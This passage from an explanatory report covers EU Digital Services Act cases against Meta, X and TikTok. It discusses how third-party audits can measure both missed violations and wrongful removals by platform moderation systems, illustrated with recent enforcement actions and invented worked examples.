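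The case remains undecided. Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings. Meta can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, while the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators. The Commission could then fine Meta, accept commitments or drop the case.

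The Commission's suggested remedies include identity checks on advertisers, easier bulk reporting of suspected scams, exchanges of warnings with banks, and better training and resources for human reviewers. Most of these could help even if Meta's classifiers stayed the same. For example, a scammer who has to prove their identity cannot easily open another account after a ban. The Commission also asks for effective measures to detect scam advertisements, but it doesn't say what share Meta has to catch. BEUC could repeat its test later to see whether Meta still rejects about 43% of the reports.

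### Children under 13

Outside evidence has a clearer role in the case about young children. Meta's terms require Facebook and Instagram users to be at least 13. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta's risk assessment contradicts extensive evidence from across the EU that roughly 10–12% of children under 13 use one or both services. The Commission adds that Meta seems to have disregarded readily available research showing that younger children are more vulnerable.

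The 10–12% is an estimate of how many children use the services, not the result of a classifier test. It could still help to measure how well Meta finds underage users when combined with the company's own records. Suppose a country has a million children under 13, and outside research shows that 100,000 of them have accounts. If Meta's records show that it has removed another 50,000 children's accounts, and none of those children has returned, it has caught 50,000 out of 150,000, or a third. The research alone would show how many children Meta had missed but not how many it had caught, and Meta's records alone would show the reverse. (These numbers are invented.)

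The Commission had both kinds of evidence. It examined Meta's internal data and documents, and it says that many civil society organisations and experts supported its work, though it does not say what each contributed.

Other allegations concern features that anyone can check. A child can open an account with a false date of birth, and Meta has no effective way to verify it. The form for reporting an underage user takes up to seven clicks to reach, and a reported child can often keep using the service without any check.

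The Commission's criticism of Meta for neglecting outside evidence is the most useful part of the case for auditors. The Commission repeated the point in December, when it said Meta should consider the best available evidence about scammers' tactics. If a careful audit shows that a platform's moderation is much weaker in Irish than in English, the platform may therefore take a legal risk by omitting the result from its next assessment. This remains uncertain while both sets of findings are preliminary.

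### Researchers' access to data

The Commission has also acted against companies for making outside research difficult. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had not given researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The companies' procedures and tools allegedly left researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Meta denied any breach. TikTok argued that relaxing its safeguards could conflict with the GDPR and asked regulators to clarify how to comply with both the GDPR and the Digital Services Act.

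The gaps that Bekavac and Mayer found in Meta's research tool fit the allegation. They collected their data before October 2025 but published the paper in 2026, and there is no sign that the Commission used it. In November 2025, soon after the Commission's findings, Meta lowered the minimum number of followers an account needs to be included in the tool, which made more posts available. The timing suggests that regulatory pressure helped, but Meta had already lowered the minimum once before the findings.

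The current status of this part of the Meta case is unclear. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) lists the parts of the wider investigation that continue, including the lack of a tool for outsiders to monitor elections in real time, but the list does not include the October finding on public data. The Commission also closed two parts of the proceedings on 30 November because it no longer had grounds to continue, but the newspaper does not report what they covered. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* reports that TikTok's case was still open when the Commission accepted separate commitments from the company about its advertising repository.

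The case against X has gone furthest. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes the breaches, which included deceptive paid checkmarks and a public collection of advertisements that did not work reliably. X also obstructed researchers' access to public data, partly by banning scraping in its terms. The Commission could confirm the ban by reading the terms, without testing any classifier.

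X had 90 working days to address problems with its advertising repository and researchers' access to data, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). Under its action plan, X will process researchers' applications for data faster, provide the data free of charge and stop using its terms to prohibit eligible researchers from scraping public data (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). An external firm will audit the changes. The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 after clarifying several points, although the European Board for Digital Services had judged it insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit arrangements.

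X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan, more than 13 months after the fine. It is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's challenge. The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee had called the decision a "secret censorship ruling", but Digital Watch points out that the DSA requires the Commission to publish such decisions.

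If the decision survives, it should help auditors who collect public posts. The changes in the plan would not protect someone who opens fake accounts or posts forbidden material to test a classifier.

### Meta's commitments on reports and appeals

Individual users had a documented influence on another part of the Meta case. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, passed dozens of their complaints to the Commission, according to Slaughter and May. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta made it too difficult to report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions.

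On 30 November 2026, the European Commission accepted Meta's commitments to make illegal content easier to report. They were the first commitments it had accepted from Meta under the DSA, as Ströbele Romero notes in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026). Meta has four months to implement them, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

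Users will be able to reach Meta's form for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). They will choose from common categories, such as fraud or illegal goods, instead of having to write a legal explanation. Meta will fill in the web address and the names of signed-in users, and will stop urging people to consult a lawyer before reporting. People who appeal will get a text box for their arguments and can attach up to three files.

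These changes should also make tests like BEUC's easier. A group that wants to report 300 advertisements individually would need 600 clicks to reach the forms, down from between 3,300 and 6,000. Meta will also separate reports of illegal content from reports of breaches of its own rules, so it will be clearer to auditors which standard they are asking Meta to apply.

But an easier form does not make the decision more accurate. Ströbele Romero reports that Meta's automation may be contributing to wrongful account bans, both when it moderates content and when it handles complaints. The group Repro Uncensored says it has recorded more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries. These reports do not show how often Meta makes mistakes, since people contact the group because they believe they have suffered one. The group's founder, Martha Dimitratou,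 wants Meta to explain who will examine the new evidence and what part automation will play.

The Commission told Ströbele Romero that ending this part of the case did not mean it had found Meta fully compliant with the rules on reporting. It can open new proceedings, but it currently has none against Meta about content moderation or appeals.

### Changes after an audit

Platforms often remove the particular items an auditor reports, but evidence that an audit improved the system behind those decisions is much harder to find.

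The most direct evidence that audits change platforms comes from TikTok, which said it had introduced new practices for moderating political advertisements after Global Witness's first Irish test in 2024. TikTok did better in the group's next test but worse in later ones. The audit probably led to a change, but the improvement either did not last or did not extend to the material in later tests.

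Instagram's labelling of AI-generated images improved greatly after Indicator's audit of March 2026, probably because Meta began to read C2PA data on Instagram. Meta had announced this change before the audit, so it might have made it anyway. Instagram also fixed the missing labels that AI Forensics had found on its web version, but the fault was in the display, not the classifier.

Auditors could better measure the effect of their reports by initially reporting only some of what they find. Suppose a group finds 200 scam advertisements and reports 100 of them, chosen at random. A week later, 60 of the reported advertisements and 35 of the others are gone, so the reports account for about 25 of the 60 removals. The comparison matters because some advertisements disappear for other reasons. TikTok said that many of the advertisements BEUC reported had gone before it could review them. The method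 raises an ethical problem, because the group has to leave 100 known scams unreported for a week. A shorter delay would reduce the harm but might miss slow decisions.

To find out whether the classifier had improved, the group would have to test new scams as well.

### The risk of removing too much

Critics of tougher moderation object that audits can encourage platforms to remove acceptable posts. If an auditor tests only forbidden posts, the platform can improve its result by lowering the threshold for removal, even if doing so causes more mistakes overall. The invented figures below show how this could happen with 10,000 posts.

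| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts removed, out of 200 | 120 | 160 |
| Acceptable posts removed, out of 9,800 | 30 | 150 |
| Recall | 60% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 52% |

The auditor would report that recall had risen from 60% to 80%. However, the platform has removed 120 more acceptable posts in order to remove 40 more violating ones.

Regulation can strengthen this incentive. *Automation in Moderation*, a legal article, argues that rules which encourage automated screening threaten free expression and privacy and give platforms more power over speech. The Commission's call for Meta to detect scam advertisements more effectively may encourage such screening, because a company could hardly check millions of advertisements without software. Mistakes in screening advertisements usually do less harm than mistakes with political speech, but an honest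 business can still lose customers when a platform rejects its advertisement.

According to documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen and described by EFF, Meta's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic material "77 percent of the time". This presumably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, a precision of 23%, because deleting 77% of all peaceful Arabic posts would have removed most Arabic conversation from Facebook. Meta's systems also missed many cases of hate speech, so the company could not have solved both problems just by moving a threshold.

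### Meta's mistakes in autumn 2026

Several wrongful restrictions in autumn 2026 made the objection more urgent. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) describes cases affecting a Brazilian presidential campaign, an American protest movement and a US Senate candidate in Florida. Meta blamed errors in its systems each time.

On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings coalition for about 90 minutes, at the height of a national day of action that encouraged early voting. Administrators could not get back into the account for several more hours. Meta first blamed an unusually high rate of activity, then said the next day that its network security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts.

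If either explanation is right, Meta's systems reacted to how someone was using the account, and a content classifier did not cause the suspension. An auditor who tested Instagram with political posts from a small account would probably not have discovered the problem. One who checked the coalition's account the next morning would have found it online. The case shows how much harm a brief mistake can do, but it is not evidence that Meta's classifiers had become too strict.

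In Brazil, President Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court on 10 October that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. It alleged that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts. It also pointed out that Meta's translation software had changed "future prisoner" to "future president" in comments about Bolsonaro. Folha de S. Paulo reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts faced restrictions that Bolsonaro's did not. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. Bolsonaro's campaign later said that Meta had treated it unfairly too.

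The court acted much faster than the Commission usually does. On 15 October it ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or face a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Four days later it found Meta's response inadequate and gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either candidate. Meta listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours whenever its software restricted a presidential campaign's advertising account. The change is documented, but it followed a candidate's complaint and court orders, not an independent audit.

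Lula won the runoff on 25 October. By early November the court had not decided whether to fine Meta, and federal prosecutors had started a separate civil case. Electoral prosecutors argued that the errors differed between the candidates and that this undermined Meta's technical explanation. A difference alone does not prove bias, because one campaign may have posted more often or used its accounts differently.

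### Measuring both kinds of error

In response to such mistakes, EFF recommends that platforms use automation to help human moderators instead of replacing them, and that people decide appeals promptly. It also recommends that companies regularly check their systems for bias, especially in languages with little training data and in conflict zones, and audit any outside suppliers. It urges lawmakers not to require automated moderation, either directly or in effect.

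These proposals leave the companies to check themselves, so users would still have to trust the results. Third-party audits can partly solve this problem if they measure wrongful removals as well as missed violations. The Twitch audit measured both and found that AutoMod missed most hateful messages while blocking many harmless ones. Lowering the threshold would have been a poor response, because AutoMod needed to get better at telling hateful messages from harmless ones. Singh and colleagues likewise measured precision and recall on Bluesky.

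The objection is therefore strongest against tests that contain only forbidden material, and auditors can often fix these tests by adding acceptable posts that are similarly hard to classify. A test of hate-speech moderation could include news reports that quote abuse and posts by people describing abuse they received. For scam advertisements, auditors could submit honest advertisements for savings accounts from newly verified businesses. They should not report honest advertisements as scams as a test, since a wrongful removal could harm a real company.

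A test that includes both scams and honest ads can show regulators whether a platform caught more scams by improving its software or by rejecting more honest advertisers. It cannot determine how many wrongful removals are acceptable for each additional scam caught. Tech Policy Press notes that civil society groups and lawmakers have sometimes demanded more or less automation without understanding what they were asking for. An auditor can make the choice clearer by reporting missed scams and wrongful removals at several score thresholds, or at each available setting if the platform doesn't provide scores.

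Matched pairs could also have helped in Brazil. An auditor could have taken 100 acceptable campaign messages, made two versions of each that differed only in the candidate's name, and posted them from similar accounts in random order. If Meta had restricted 12 of the messages about Lula and two of those about Bolsonaro, the court would have had evidence of unequal treatment that did not depend on how the campaigns had used their own accounts. If Meta had restricted 12 of each, the auditor would have found no difference between the candidates, but would still have found that the system wrongly restricted 12% of the messages.
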